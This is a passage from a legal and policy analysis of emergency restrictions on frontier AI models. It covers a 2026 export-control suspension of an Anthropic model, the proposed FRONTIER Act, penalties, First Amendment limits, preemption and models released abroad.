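The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to new guardrails and classifiers against jailbreaks, according to CyberScoop, and access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

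Defenders of the order can fairly say that it worked quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that, if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. A slower procedure would have left the model available during that dispute.

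But export law was poorly suited to the danger. The order's terms would have let an American attacker keep using Fable 5, and American users lost access only because Anthropic had no way to separate them from foreign ones. Export law is even less suited to open-weight models, because its rules exempt software that is already widely available. It also required no public reasons and no statement of what would end the suspension. The FRONTIER Act would require both in a final order.

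The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat. Its exclusivity clause makes section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who relied on some lesser danger, or on foreign access alone, could argue that the clause didn't apply and use export law instead. The government could then avoid section 8's stricter procedure by making a weaker case against the model. The clause should cover any restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities.

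The June suspension lasted nineteen days, so it would also have fitted within the term of one provisional order. If Commerce had used section 8 and then let the order lapse, Anthropic would have received a hearing, but no court would have ruled on the evidence.

### Stopping a safe model or acting too late

Stopping a safe model does harm. CEPA argues that the June order hurt people defending computer systems, who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that excessive controls push customers towards foreign products and encourage other countries to develop them. Those customers may not return when the order ends, and the products they switch to may have weaker safeguards.

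Acting too late can cost far more, but how much depends on the form of release. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and they need 45 days to find out. If the model is hosted, leaving it online during the investigation costs about 12 expected deaths:

10% × 1,000 × 45/365 ≈ 12

If the developer is about to publish the weights, nobody can reverse the decision when the results arrive. Over the five years in which attackers might find the model useful, publication costs 500 expected deaths:

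10% × 1,000 × 5 = 500

The same 45-day delay therefore prevents about forty times as many deaths when it comes before an open-weight release. At $10 million a life, it would be worth up to $5 billion, compared with about $120 million for the hosted model. The ratio depends on the five years and assumes that no other available model already gives the same help. The 10% and the 1,000 don't affect it, because both appear in each calculation.

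The definition of "imminent" can reverse this result. If it means that people are about to die, officials can rarely stop an open-weight release. They could more easily restrict a hosted model that an attacker was already using, even though waiting does less harm in that case. The FRONTIER Act's wording avoids that reading, but a statute should treat harm as imminent when officials have their last chance to prevent it.

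To stop a release, officials also need to know about it in advance. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its risk assessment when it deploys the model, and the outside bodies that must refer imminent risks to Commerce assess only the largest developers. An order issued after the weights are published binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It covers modified versions of the model by default, but it does not bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and acts independently.

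A drafter could close both gaps with a rule like this:

A risk is imminent if waiting would remove the last practical chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm is months or years away. If a developer's own tests or a required test shows that a model could materially help someone make a listed weapon or a dangerous pathogen, the developer must give thirty days' notice before publishing the model's weights.

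Open-weight developers would object that officials could always call the risk imminent, because every publication is the last chance to intervene. They would be right, so the other conditions for a delay matter more. Officials would still need evidence of a material risk of catastrophe, and a judge should be able to end the delay if the officials had only a general suspicion of open models.

### Fines, prison and court orders

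A developer may make more money by ignoring an order and paying the penalty than by obeying. Suppose its revenue is $50 billion a year and the suspended model brings in a third of that, about $46 million a day. It would keep $36 million a day after a FRONTIER Act penalty of $10 million a day, or $26 million after the Kill Switch Act's $20 million, before the cost of running the model. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about 33 days of the model's revenue.

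The calculation is less favourable to the developer if prosecutors can count several violations on the same day. Even so, a penalty that rises with worldwide revenue deters a very large company better than a fixed sum does.

State penalties for ordinary breaches are even lower. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its framework, and New York's amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching its reporting and assessment duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

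Daily penalties work badly for open-weight releases. Publishing weights takes an afternoon, and a developer can remove its own copy the next day while thousands of others remain in use. The government would argue that the violation continues while those copies circulate, but a court might count only one day, and a start-up with no revenue may not be able to pay even one day's penalty. A statute should therefore set a separate penalty for publication, with a high minimum such as €15 million. That figure comes from the EU's alternative cap, where it is a maximum, so the American text would have to state that it is a minimum.

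Prison deters people whom fines don't, including a founder who expects the company to fail anyway or who publishes weights on principle. But prosecutors must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, the trial may come years after the release, and fear of prosecution may drive careful people out of jobs where they could prevent a dangerous release.

A court can stop a release before it happens, without proof of a guilty mind. If a developer has violated an emergency order or is about to, the FRONTIER Act requires the court to order compliance without the usual proof that money couldn't repair the damage. Managers who then defy the court risk punishment for contempt.

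The FRONTIER Act reserves its criminal penalty for people who wilfully violate an emergency order or direct someone else to do so. That offence is relatively easy to prove, because the prosecutor only needs to show that the order existed and that the defendant knew of it and deliberately disobeyed. The jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic. But the offence can't apply to a developer that hides its test results and publishes before officials learn of the danger, so the recklessness offence drafted earlier is still necessary for that case.

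### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment limits how Congress and the states can use any of these powers. How strict those limits are depends partly on whether publishing a model, or letting it answer questions, counts as speech.

Developers challenging a ban on a release can cite favorable precedents on software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers who publish weights can make the same argument, since other scientists study weights to learn how models work. The model's answers look even more like speech, and readers have a right to receive information.

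The government can answer that people download weights to run them, not to read billions of numbers for a message. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did. A release ban would target a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, so the same reasoning could apply.

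The law on outputs is less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death. A higher court may well disagree. A ban that depends on what information a model gives out is also harder to describe as a rule about function alone.

Even full First Amendment protection wouldn't rule out a ban. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach them peaceful methods. That law covered people who knowingly dealt with a listed group, whereas a developer publishes to everyone. The government would need to show that its ban was narrow. The exclusion for public information, the requirement of a catastrophic risk, and the option to publish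 a version without the dangerous knowledge all help show this.

### Orders before publication

Courts are most reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. If weights are speech, that standard could bring back the narrow meaning of "imminent" that the draft above is meant to avoid.

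The closest precedent favours the government. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though no attack was imminent. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The same comparison supports delaying the release of an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic.

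But it was one trial judge's decision, and no appeals court ruled on it. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, because the order no longer protected anything. An order against publishing weights would become useless just as quickly if a copy leaked.

A court may decide the next case on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed only a brief restraint before a judge decided, and required the censor to go to court and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary judicial review look vulnerable under that rule, at least for open-weight releases. The AEGIS draft is much safer on this point. A hearing before a judge within fourteen days would reduce the problem without making officials wait for a judge's permission before acting.

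An order against a hosted service is easier to defend. The government can present it as closing an unsafe business until the owner makes it safe, and the developer can still publish research about the model.

### Vague criminal laws

A criminal statute is void if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities as too vague. A developer would argue that a ban on "unreasonable" risk is similarly vague, and that nobody agrees on how to measure the risk.

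The prosecution would cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down as too vague a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes carrying a serious potential risk of injury, because judges had to imagine how someone ordinarily commits each crime. But the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A recklessness offence would be that kind of law, since the jury would judge a real release and the documents behind it.

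*Johnson* is a greater threat to the clauses on autonomous conduct because, like the law in that case, they require a court to imagine a hypothetical person's crime. Specifying that this person had the same information as the model narrows the question, but the court would still have to answer it. The clauses are safer in a law that imposes civil penalties, because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws.

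Requiring awareness of the risk also protects a developer that honestly misjudged where the line was. A legislature could go further and let a developer ask the regulator for a written opinion before release. A developer that disclosed all its test results and followed the opinion would have a complete defence to a criminal charge. The ban shouldn't make an opinion compulsory, because regulators might be slow to answer or too cautious.

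### Federal override of state law

A federal statute can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the section targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

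The text is less clear than the summary. It doesn't define "new", so California could argue that SB 53 was already in force and imposes nothing new. A state could apparently still ban reckless release, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. It probably couldn't require outsiders to test a model before release, since the section covers evaluation by anyone other than the developer. Generally applicable laws remain in force, so New Jersey could still prosecute a developer for recklessly risking widespread injury.

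Developers have a strong case for one national rule. A model released online is available in every state, so the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country. Conflicting tests would also take up money and staff time without making anyone safer. A federal agency can also see classified intelligence that a state attorney general can't.

The case for keeping state law is that states can act when the federal government doesn't. They passed their laws while Congress was still debating, and a state can also act if a president refuses to use an emergency power against a favoured company. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority if there is no strong federal law, although CNA reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

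Trahan's revision would settle much of this by making federal law a minimum. That is the safer choice while nobody knows whether the federal agency will be competent or willing to act. If Congress wants uniform rules, it could limit them to report formats and testing methods, and leave states free to punish a reckless release.

### Models published abroad

A ban is easiest to enforce against a developer with offices, staff and customers in the country. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, though some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. Foreign companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply, but a company that sells nothing in Europe and uploads its weights to a foreign website has little to lose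 by ignoring the Act.

American courts presume that a federal statute doesn't apply to conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so. The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce isn't enough. An American company might therefore move its release to a foreign subsidiary and argue that the law no longer applies. The statute should expressly cover releases anywhere by American companies and their subsidiaries, as well as foreign releases offered to people in the United States.

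Even a clearly worded law won't bring a foreign laboratory into court. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, but can regulate it better at home. A government can order domestic websites and cloud companies to stop distributing or running a dangerous foreign model. This would hinder casual users more than determined attackers, who can download the weights elsewhere and run them on their own machines.

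Opponents of a ban can say that it would burden American companies while attackers used foreign models. This objection is strongest when a foreign model already gives attackers the same help, and a court can consider that when it measures how much risk the release adds. The objection is much weaker when the American model would be the first to give that help to anyone who wants it. Stopping that release gives governments time to tighten screening of DNA orders and to negotiate with the few countries able to produce the next such model.
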